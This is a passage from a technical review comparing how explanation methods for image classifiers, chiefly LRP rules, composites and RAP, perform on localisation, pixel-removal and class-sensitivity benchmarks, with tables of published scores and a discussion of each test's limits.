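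A larger limitation of the comparison is that each LRP baseline used a single rule rather than a composite. The baselines were LRP-α1β0, LRP-α2β1 and gradient × input, which stood in for LRP-ε. The experiment therefore cannot show that RAP finds objects better than LRP as practitioners now configure it. Nam and colleagues later reported that relative sectional propagation located objects better than RAP and the other methods that pass relevance back to the first convolutional layer.

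### Composites against single rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether composites place more relevance on objects than a single rule used in every layer. They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 and VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their composites used LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a very small ε in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, and some added the flat rule at the input.

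They used bounding boxes to measure the inside-total ratio for positive relevance. They also measured a weighted version, which multiplies the ratio by the image's area and divides it by the object's area. In the 100-pixel example, the weighted score would be 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A uniform map always has a weighted score of 1, and the weighting gives small objects more effect on the average.

| Configuration | CaffeNet, weighted | CaffeNet, unweighted | VGG-16, weighted | VGG-16, unweighted |
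|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| LRP-α2β1 throughout | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| LRP-α1β0 throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On CaffeNet, every composite beat every single rule. The results for VGG-16 are more mixed, although Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly outperform other methods on both datasets. The best composite also came first on VGG-16, but the composite with α1β0 only tied with LRP-α2β1 on the weighted score, and on the unweighted score it was slightly worse than both αβ rules used throughout the network. The published table prints the label for LRP-α2β1 twice in its ImageNet half. The values above assume that the row with a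 weighted score of 1.797 belongs to a composite without the flat rule. If the labels are the other way round, LRP-α2β1 did even better.

The difference between the datasets makes sense because LRP-αβ, when applied to every layer, barely responds to the class being explained. In a Pascal VOC photograph of several objects, it therefore puts relevance on the wrong ones, which lowers the score. ImageNet images have one labelled class each, and the average bounding box fills 55% of the image, so highlighting everything that stands out lowers the score only slightly. On VGG-16, composites kept more of their advantage for objects whose boxes filled at most a quarter of the image. For these objects, the best composite placed 40% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 33% for LRP-α2β1 and 31% for LRP-α1β0.

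### Finding the object and explaining the decision

All these scores rest on the assumption that the network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything around it with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit more, especially for small objects. The two networks therefore relied mainly on objects, but not necessarily on objects alone. Classifiers sometimes fail to recognise a cow on a beach, which suggests that they also use the grass that usually surrounds cows. If a network uses the grass, a correct map will highlight some of it, and an outline test will count that as an error.

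IoU can also be low for a correct map, because it depends on how much of the object the map covers, and a network may use only a small part of the object. If a network recognises a dog by its face alone, and the face makes up a fifth of the dog's pixels, a map that marks exactly the face has an IoU of 0.2. A map that wrongly marks the whole dog has an IoU of 1.

RAP's results illustrate how much outlining an object differs from explaining a classifier's decision. Nam and colleagues compared RAP's mIOU of 62.23 on ImageNet with the scores of four programs developed to outline objects, which had extra supervision such as bounding boxes. RAP beat three of them, which scored from 57.30 to 62.12, and lost to the fourth, which scored 64.22. This is impressive for a method applied to VGG-16, which learned only from class labels. But the fourth program got the highest score in this test of explanations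 without examining VGG-16's decision, and its outlines would stay the same if VGG-16 gave a different answer for a different reason.

RAP may therefore score well because neurons in a network trained to recognise objects tend to respond strongly to them. Ranking neurons by influence puts these neurons near the top, and the resulting map can cover a husky without showing why the network chose "husky" over "malamute". Photographs with one large object make the problem worse. In the pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant pixel lies on the object, always choosing the centre of the image already works well. A different test is needed to check whether RAP's maps change with the class being explained.

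Outline tests are better at exposing bad maps than at ranking good ones. If covering the object lowers the logit most, a map that scores about the same as a uniform map is missing something important. But when two maps both lie mostly on the object, a higher score may only mean that one follows the outline more closely. High scores are especially easy to get with bounding boxes. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that high box scores largely reflected saturation of the measure, and that the maps were much less accurate when compared with exact masks. Their benchmark covers only a transformer version of LRP, on one network, and has no LRP or RAP results for convolutional networks.

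Comparing maps with human attention has the same problem as comparing them with object outlines. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared maps with recordings of where people looked and treated the recordings as ground truth. Close agreement shows that a map resembles human attention, which may differ from what the network used. The study applied LRP variants only to newer architectures, not to convolutional networks.

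### Grids of photographs

A test can allow for background by counting the whole photograph as the right answer. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive relevance for one class fell on its own photograph. For the class "cow", relevance on the grass behind the cow therefore counted as correct. A uniform map would score 25%. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, to ensure that each contained strong evidence for its class.

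A composite of LRP rules did best overall on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. It used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and z^B at the input. When Rao and colleagues replaced z+ with LRP-γ, the result depended heavily on γ. Values up to 0.01 gave poor localisation at the pixels, while 0.1 and 0.25 worked well.

Their explanation is that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the signs that relevance has near the output, where most methods already distinguish the four photographs well. The pixel map then largely repeats this coarse division and leaves out the negative contributions in the layers between. A high score can therefore come from ignoring part of the network's computation, which makes the result less favourable to LRP.

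The correct answer is still uncertain if the photographs share features. In a grid with two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph can raise the logit for the breed in the other, so assigning relevance to that fur would be correct. Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty by processing the photographs separately and giving each its own classification layers, so that the other three could not affect its logit. LRP and the gradient methods then assigned almost no relevance to the disconnected photographs. Grad-CAM combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps using averaged gradients. When two photographs showed the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the logit.

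This test checks only whether a method avoids pixels without influence, not how it distributes relevance within a photograph. A method that passes on one network may also fail on another. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can make the z+ rule give high relevance to pixels without influence, as the rule did for x₁ in the previous section.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) combined the grid test with a test of stability. They added random noise to each image 100 times and kept only the pixels that reliably stayed among the most relevant. They tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, with LRP on the four convolutional ones. For pixel-level maps, LRP and RISE had the best balance of stability and localisation. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's score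 changes. Gradients sometimes scored higher on localisation, but almost none of their pixels were stable, so their localisation score was based on very little of the map.

RISE had performed poorly on the grids of Rao and colleagues, who measured all positive relevance instead of only the stable top pixels. The ranking of methods thus depends on the scoring, even when the images are very similar. LRP did well in both studies, which makes its result more credible. Neither study included RAP.

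### Questions about artificial scenes

CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek used these questions to obtain masks automatically. The software records where every object is and stores each question as a series of steps, such as selecting all the cyan objects and then the spheres among them. These steps identify the objects that matter for the answer, and the pixels of those objects form the mask.

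The benchmark has 10,000 pictures with 3 to 10 objects each, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve comparisons or positions. Different questions about the same picture have different masks, so highlighting every object is no longer enough. The tested network combined convolutional layers for the picture with a recurrent network for the question and answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

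Arras and colleagues measured mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy, or the inside-total ratio, is the share of total relevance that falls inside the object's mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. They tested LRP-ε in every layer, LRP-α1β0 in every layer, and two composites of these rules. They also tested three special rules for the input layer and merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers. LRP-α1β0 in all hidden layers with z^B at the input performed best. The composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers was as good or slightly worse, the one with LRP-ε in all fully connected layers was consistently worse, and LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly. Merging batch normalisation did not help.

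The table compares the winning setting with some of the nine other methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

| Method | Mass, simple questions | Rank, simple questions | Mass, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 with z^B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
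| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

On the simple questions, LRP placed 85% of its relevance mass on the right object, about 11% on other objects and 4% on the background.

The absolute scores are less impressive than they look because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself. This raises every method's scores, and someone explaining an ordinary classifier could not do it. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but 0.27 with black. The best mass scores also came from squaring the relevance values before adding them up, which gives large values more weight. If the relevance in the 100-pixel example is uniform within each region, squaring would raise the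 object's share from 0.60 to 0.87 without any improvement in the map. LRP leads by a wide margin on rank accuracy, which depends less on such choices. Samek is also one of LRP's inventors, so this benchmark, like RAP's, comes partly from people with a stake in the method that won.

The result conflicts with the claim by Sarpong and Commey that composites are empirically more faithful than any single rule. On CLEVR-XAI, using one rule in all the hidden layers worked best, and on VGG-16 some composites had no clear advantage. The network's design may explain the difference. In CLEVR-XAI, the question already influences the hidden layers, so the activations help to select the right object. An ordinary classifier computes the same hidden activations whichever class one explains, so isolating that class depends more on the rules near the output. The best setting for CLEVR-XAI therefore does not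 reliably indicate the best setting for VGG-16.

### What artificial scenes leave out

The background in CLEVR pictures is always the same grey surface and contains no clue to the answer, whereas grass in a photograph can help a network recognise a cow. Arras and colleagues also repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87, almost the same as for all simple questions, which supports the choice of masks.

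Some uncertainty remains even in such a simple world. The masks exclude shadows, although a shadow could help the network recognise a shape. The score also depends partly on the network, since LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 on the answers with the highest network confidence. More generally, different networks can learn to solve the same task in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs artificial data with networks whose weights are set by hand, on the grounds that the correct attributions are trustworthy only then.

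A network may use the background even when it does not predict the class, so relevance there is not always an error. Domeniconi and colleagues, who placed geometric shapes on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, argue that it definitely is, because the background does not predict the class. But suppose glare adds 2 to both an object pixel with a signal of 1 and a background pixel with no signal, giving them values of 3 and 2. A network can subtract the background value from the object value to recover the signal. Its output then depends on the background pixel, even though that pixel alone does not help predict the class.

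LRP-0 would assign 3 to the object pixel and −2 to the background pixel, and the z+ rule would assign 1 and 0. With squared relevance, as in CLEVR-XAI, the z+ map would have a perfect mass accuracy of 1 and the LRP-0 map only 0.69. Yet only the LRP-0 map shows that the network uses the background. Statisticians call an input like this background pixel a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two sets of images designed to include suppressors, one with simple block shapes in noise and one with artificial lesions in brain scans. Its masks contain only the shapes and lesions, so relevance on a suppressor is scored as a mistake there too.

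Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the true label from the features that influence the network, two meanings of "correct" that this example conflates. They use the second meaning and measure influence by removing a component, such as a bird's wing, from an artificial image and recording how much the network's output changes. The software can render the scene without the wing, which avoids the unnatural hole that removing it from a photograph would leave. All nine methods they tested use only a network's inputs and outputs, so LRP and RAP have no scores on this benchmark.

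CLEVR-XAI is also much simpler than the tasks for which people usually want explanations. Its network has 12 layers and chooses among 28 answers, and its objects have plain colours and only three shapes. The masks mark only what the network needs for the answer, not evidence against it, so they cannot be used to test whether LRP assigns negative relevance correctly.

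## Tests that remove pixels

Removal tests replace the pixels with the highest relevance and measure how far the class score falls. If a map correctly shows which pixels the network used, replacing those pixels should lower the score more than replacing others. Unlike outline tests, removal tests don't require someone to decide in advance which pixels matter.

Bach and colleagues first tried this on black-and-white images of digits by flipping the most relevant pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, extended the idea to colour photographs. The usual procedure has four steps:

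1. Divide the image into small regions, such as squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and find the relevance of each.
2. Rank the regions by relevance.
3. Replace the first region with something uninformative, such as random colours, and record the network's new score for the class.
4. Replace the next region as well, and continue for a fixed number of steps.

Researchers call this order "most relevant first". They also run the test in the opposite order, "least relevant first", in which the score should stay high for as long as possible. For example, an image with only four regions might have a score of 10 and produce these two curves:

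| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, most relevant first | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score, least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score when the most relevant regions go first. With f(x₀) for the original score, f(x_k) for the score after k replacements and L for the number of steps,

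AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x₀) − f(x_k))

Here it is (0 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 9) / 5 = 5.8. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the two orders, which is 15 / 5 = 3. Higher values are better for both measures, which in practice are averaged over many images. A random map has an ABPC of about zero, because the reverse of a random order is also random.

Removing inputs can expose errors that conservation does not rule out. An earlier section described a small network whose output always equals x₂, although the z+ rule gives most of the relevance to x₁. With inputs of 3 and 1, setting x₁ to zero leaves the output at 1. Removing inputs in the order given by the z+ rule therefore yields an AOPC of 0.33, compared with 0.67 for LRP-0, which ranks x₂ first.

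However, the test uses only the ranking of the pixels. Vukadin and colleagues object that two maps can assign very different amounts of relevance and still get the same score because they rank the pixels in the same order. A removal test therefore cannot show whether a region given 60% of the relevance should have 60% or 30%.

### LRP against sensitivity and deconvolution

Samek and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. In each image, the researchers replaced up to 100 regions, or 15.7% of the area, with random colours, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

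In a comparison of LRP-ε, LRP-α2β1, sensitivity maps and deconvolution, LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections and deconvolution came second. Deconvolution is an older method that sends a signal backward through the filters and drops negative values at every ReLU. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-α2β1. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order.

This is good evidence that LRP finds important regions better than sensitivity does, but sensitivity was a weak baseline because it measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, whereas the test replaces whole regions. The comparison did not include gradient × input. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, though they used the parameters from the original LRP paper without tuning them for the test.

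AOPC also depends on the images and the network. It was higher for ImageNet than for the scenes, which contain evidence for their class almost everywhere. In another experiment, with small photographs, AOPC rose with the network's accuracy during training. One can therefore use AOPC to compare methods on the same network and images, but a higher AOPC on another network does not mean that the method works better there.

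### RAP and the least relevant pixels

In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam and colleagues ran the test with the least relevant pixels first to check RAP's negative relevance. They took 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and set pixels to zero in steps of 100, up to 4,000 pixels, or about 8% of the image. They measured accuracy instead of the score. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, accuracy hardly fell with RAP, but it fell rapidly with the other methods that assign negative relevance.

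This supports the claim that negative relevance in RAP marks pixels with little influence. The test is less fair as a comparison with LRP, because the lowest relevance in LRP marks evidence against the class. In the four-neuron example, RAP ranks neuron 4 lowest, and removing it leaves the output at 1. LRP-0 ranks neuron 3 lowest, and removing it raises the output to 3. Both results are consistent with the maps. But the network had classified every photograph correctly at the start, so accuracy could only fall, and LRP could not score higher for finding evidence against the class.

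Even so, removing evidence against a class should not make accuracy fall rapidly. Nam and colleagues suggest that changes to colours and shapes can disturb the classification by themselves. In LRP-α2β1 maps, negative points lie among positive ones on the object, so setting the negative pixels to zero also makes holes in the object. Similarly, when Nyiri and Gibaru restored pixel values in order of LRP relevance, the accuracy of a cat and dog classifier rose sharply as they added the last 20%, which had the lowest relevance. Negative relevance in LRP is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing individual pixels.

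Vukadin and colleagues later tested RAP with ROAD, a removal test that replaces each removed pixel with a weighted combination of neighbouring pixels. They ran it both with the most relevant pixels removed first, where lower scores are better, and with the least relevant removed first, where higher scores are better. Their ImageNet results are below.

| Method | VGG-16, most relevant first | VGG-16, least relevant first | ResNet-50, most relevant first | ResNet-50, least relevant first |
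|---|---|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.184 | 0.792 | 0.266 | 0.836 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.199 | 0.762 | – | – |
| RAP | 0.216 | 0.770 | 0.420 | 0.689 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.226 | 0.776 | – | – |
| LRP-ε | 0.300 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.302 | 0.669 | 0.452 | 0.773 |
| Gradient × input | 0.352 | 0.619 | – | – |
| Random map | 0.585 | 0.587 | – | – |

On VGG-16, RAP performed about as well as the two LRP-αβ rules in both removal orders. On ResNet-50, it had the worst score of all 11 methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first, although Nam and colleagues had found it stable in the same test. The two studies filled the removed pixels differently, and Vukadin and colleagues describe RAP with a slightly different formula, so differences in implementation may explain the conflicting results. Until someone resolves the conflict, RAP's stability on ResNet-50 is doubtful.

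Vukadin and colleagues' own method, absLRP, did well on both networks. On VGG-16, its scores did not differ significantly from those of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested R-LRP by keeping only the most relevant pixels, which amounts to running the least-relevant-first test almost to the end. On the cats and dogs, when they kept 15% of the input values, the network reached an accuracy of 0.81 with R-LRP and 0.62 with the next best rule. Guessing would give about 0.5 with two classes, so the difference is large. But they compared R-LRP only with single rules, such as LRP-γ and LRP-α2β1, and not with composites.

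### Comparing rules and settings

In November 2026, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* reported ABPC for several rules on 200 photographs. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred 16-by-16-pixel squares in both orders. They tested VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden activations can be negative.

The table includes two of their own proposals. The activity-weighted rule divides a neuron's relevance between its positive and negative contributions according to how active the neuron is. If its activation is a quarter of the highest in its layer, the positive contributions receive a quarter of the relevance and the negative ones receive the rest. On VGG-16, both amounts are positive if the logit is positive, so inhibiting neurons gain positive relevance, as they do in RAP. Sinkhorn relevance propagation (SRP) repeatedly adjusts the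 flow of relevance through the whole network instead of finishing one layer at a time.

| Rule | ABPC, VGG-16 | ABPC, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Seconds per image, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ | 0.431 | 0.216 (repaired) | 0.16 |
| LRP-α2β1, repaired | 0.431 | – | 0.26 |
| SRP with negative contributions | 0.427 | – | 93 |
| Activity-weighted | 0.419 | 0.249 | 0.24 |
| SRP | 0.329 | – | 22 |
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
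| Gradient × input | 0.053 | 0.063 | – |
| Random map | −0.001 | – | – |

On VGG-16, LRP-0 was barely better than a random map. Its low score is partly a result of testing squares instead of single pixels, because its relevance alternates in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancels when summed within a square. The z+ rule and LRP-α2β1 scored the same, although only LRP-α2β1 produces negative relevance, which represents evidence against the class.

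The ranking of the rules changes with the network, so a rule that does best on one is not a safe default for another. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, LRP-0 no longer equals gradient × input, and it does as well as the z+ rule. The z+ rule also needs a repair there, because it loses a median of 45% of the output at skip connections where both terms are negative. In the 2015 comparison, LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-α2β1, whereas LRP-0, which is LRP-ε with ε set to zero, fails on VGG-16.

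*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) used AOPC to test whether merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers before running LRP helps. It extended this merging, called canonisation, to DenseNet, where a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. If the normalisation subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, for example, the ReLU outputs zero whenever the input to the normalisation is below 0.5. Replacing every input below 0.5 with 0.5 and then normalising gives the same result, and it puts the normalisation next to the convolution that can absorb it.

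They used photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and blurred the most relevant regions. The table shows AOPC before and after canonisation.

| Network | LRP-α1β0 | Composite with α2β1 | EpsilonPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

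Canonisation made a large difference on DenseNet-121 and almost none on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0 it made the composite with α2β1 much worse, so it is safer to measure its effect than to assume that it helps.

Pahde and colleagues also searched for the best values of γ on VGG-13. They divided the network into four groups of layers and tried six values between 0 and 10 in each, with and without canonisation, which gave 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. High values in the lowest layers produced less noisy maps and did best on removal, localisation and sparseness. This agrees with the usual advice to favour positive contributions in the layers near the input. But canonisation changed which γ in the lowest layers gave the best removal score. Each measure also had a different best configuration overall, so the map depends partly on which measure is used to choose γ.

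### Unnatural images

The main objection to removal tests is that they use images unlike any in the network's training data, such as a photograph with 100 squares of random colours. The score may fall because the squares cover evidence the network used or because the network wasn't trained on such images, and the test cannot separate these causes.

A result from Nyiri and Gibaru suggests that small changes to an image can matter a lot. They blackened the 1% of pixels that ResNet-50's maps ranked lowest and gave the images to VGG networks, whose accuracy was 82%. When the VGG networks' own maps were used to choose the pixels, accuracy was about 90%. They conclude that the networks use different pixels. But scattered black dots may also disturb a VGG network wherever they fall on something it needs to recognise.

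The fill determines how much each region changes. Black hardly changes a black cat but changes a white one a lot. Filling with the average colour does little to a grey road, so the road will seem unimportant even if the network relied on it. Random colours change almost everything, but they also add edges and textures. A method's rank can therefore depend on the colours of the regions it selects.

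The network can be retrained on altered images so that its training data includes the fill. If accuracy stays low after retraining, the removed pixels contained information that the network cannot recover from the rest. However, retraining changes the weights, so the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the maps. If two parts of an object identify it equally well, the original network may use one and the retrained network the other. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the class, for example when a blank area has the outline of a dog. Nyiri and Gibaru give this as their reason for not masking the relevant pixels, although keeping only those pixels can leave the same outline.

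In-painting avoids retraining by filling the gap with plausible content. ROAD does a simple version of this by combining neighbouring pixels. According to Vukadin and colleagues, this makes the rankings from the two orders agree more often, which suggests that cruder fills caused some of the disagreement. But a good in-painting method may restore the evidence the test was supposed to remove. If it redraws a missing part of a wheel from the rest of the wheel, the score will stay high even though that part was important.

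Researchers can also report both orders. In the four-region example, suppose each replaced region lowers the score by an extra 0.5 because it looks strange. AOPC rises from 5.8 to 6.8, but ABPC stays at 3 because the extra drop is the same in both orders. This correction works only if strange-looking regions lower the score equally everywhere in the image.

Vukadin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a relevance map should explain the current image and need not predict what happens after a change. Suppose a network can recognise a bicycle from either wheel alone. A map that divides the relevance equally between the wheels is reasonable, yet removing one wheel does not lower the score. The score would also stay the same if that wheel had no influence. Removal tests are therefore most informative when the pieces of evidence contribute independently.

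### Why covering the object helps

The fill probably disturbs a dog classifier more when it covers part of the dog than when it covers part of the lawn. This gives an advantage to maps that cover the whole object, especially when the test removes the least relevant pixels first.

Suppose a dog on a lawn fills 25 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and the network uses only the 5 pixels of its face. The correct map marks the face and gives zero to everything else. Another map marks the entire dog evenly. If the test removes the 8 least relevant pixels, the face stays intact under both maps. But the correct map ranks the dog's body as low as the lawn, so on average about two of the 8 pixels will come from the body, and the resulting holes may lower the network's score. With the map of the whole dog, the test removes only lawn. That map can therefore do better on the test than the correct one, even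 though it doesn't show which part of the dog the network used.

Removing the most relevant pixels first is a better test of this. Five steps remove the whole face if the pixels are ranked by the correct map, but on average just one of the face's five pixels if they are ranked by the map of the whole dog. ABPC combines this test with the one that removes the least relevant pixels first, so it keeps some of the bias, and Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it rewards maps that cover the object.

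RAP's own test removed only 8% of each image, and background covers much more than that in the average ImageNet image. RAP's result on this test may therefore largely reflect the same ability that made it successful on object outlines. The scores from removing the most relevant pixels first are better evidence of whether RAP ranks the parts of an object correctly. On VGG-16, RAP's score is between those of LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1.

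## Tests that change the class or the weights

A relevance map explains one class score of one trained network, so it should change if the class or the network changes. Researchers can keep the same image and compute the map for a different class, such as "elephant" instead of "zebra" for a photograph that shows both animals. If a method's maps hardly change, the method is class-agnostic, and its maps cannot show why the network preferred one class to another. Researchers can also replace some of the trained weights with random numbers, which ruins the classifier, and compute the map for the same image again. If the maps hardly change after this, the method makes little use of what the replaced layers had learned.

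Passing these checks proves little. A program that draws random dots would pass both, since it never draws the same picture twice.

### Zebras and elephants

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested whether LRP maps change with the target class in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the z^B rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in all the others. For each photograph they made four maps, one for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from its top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, the map highlighted both animals whichever one was the target class.

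Maps from the z+ rule change little with the class, and the cause must lie in how the rule divides relevance among neurons. One proposed explanation is that only active neurons and the winners of max pooling can receive relevance, and these are the same for every class. That cannot be the whole reason, because gradient × input passes its signal through the same neurons and its maps do change with the class.

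Their repair, contrastive LRP (CLRP), computes a second map for the opposite of the class and subtracts it:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

Both maps start with the same total relevance. In CLRP1, the opposite map starts with the class's score spread evenly over all the other classes. In CLRP2, it starts from the same class with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed. Suppose a pixel on the zebra has a relevance of 0.5 in the "zebra" map and 0.3 in the opposite map, and a pixel on the elephant has 0.4 and 0.45. The "zebra" map shows both animals at similar strength, while the contrastive map gives the zebra pixel 0.2 and the elephant pixel 0.

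The contrastive LRP (CLRP) maps separated zebras from elephants, even in photographs of mixed herds. Gu and colleagues made the pointing game harder by requiring a whole group of highly relevant pixels to lie inside the bounding box. CLRP was consistently more accurate than LRP. In another test, they covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the most relevant point and measured the fall in the class's activation.

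| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |

The gain over LRP on VGG-16 is small, and Guided Backprop did best there even though its maps barely depend on the class. Covering one patch therefore tests whether a method finds something important, which a method can do without distinguishing between classes.

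The same problem affects hidden neurons. For a photograph of a toy shop, Gu and colleagues explained eight neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. LRP gave all eight nearly the same map, while CLRP2 highlighted a toy lion for one neuron, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third. Covering the patch that CLRP2 highlighted for a neuron often lowered that neuron's activation more than the others'. However, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps of similar classes still look alike.

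Softmax-gradient LRP, which Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida proposed in 2019, also subtracts the other classes but weights them by the derivative of the softmax. If three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the derivatives of the first probability with respect to the three logits are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The second class therefore counts three times as much as the third, whereas CLRP1 would treat them equally. This weighting suits a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over its closest competitor.

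### RAP and the second class

The main evidence on RAP comes from *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021). Gur and Wolf also helped to develop RAP, so they knew the method well, but here they were proposing a competitor, attribution guided factorization (AGF). AGF sends both relevance and gradients backward. In each layer, it uses the relevance to split activations and gradients into foreground and background, and adds the foreground parts to the relevance.

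One test used VGG-19 on photographs with two clearly visible objects and compared the maps each method produced for the two classes. RAP and LRP each produced similar maps for both classes. Grad-CAM separated the objects, but only coarsely. The two contrastive versions of LRP also separated them, but their maps concentrated on edges.

Gur and colleagues compared methods numerically by removing pixels from the ImageNet validation photographs, least relevant first, and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. They ran the test once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the true class. Where the network is wrong, a class-specific map for the true class should mark the evidence for that class as relevant, so those pixels are removed later and accuracy should stay higher. FullGrad, in the table below, adds up gradient information from all layers.

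| Method | Map of predicted class | Map of true class |
|---|---|---|
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| FullGrad | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| LRP with the z+ rule | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| LRP-αβ | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 |

The scores of RAP and LRP did not change. RAP did better than Grad-CAM with maps of the predicted class but worse with maps of the true class.

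The table alone does not prove that RAP is class-agnostic. When VGG-19 classifies a photograph correctly, the predicted class is the true class, so the two maps are identical. Only misclassified photographs can change a score, and the average could stay the same even if their maps differ slightly. Integrated gradients also gained only 0.1, although it is computed from derivatives of the requested class's score. The case against RAP is convincing because the photographs with two objects support the same conclusion. Both LRP results concern single rules, and Gur and colleagues did not test a composite.

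They also compared the maps with object masks. On ImageNet, they explained the class that VGG-19 predicted. On Pascal VOC 2012, they trained a network that can assign several labels to one photograph, and explained each class to which it gave a probability above 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a map ranks the object's pixels above the background across all thresholds.

| Method | Pixel accuracy, ImageNet | mAP, ImageNet | Pixel accuracy, VOC | mAP, VOC |
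|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGF | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |
| RAP | 78.8 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 39.6 |
| FullGrad | 75.8 | 70.6 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| LRP with the z+ rule | 74.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 40.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.7 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
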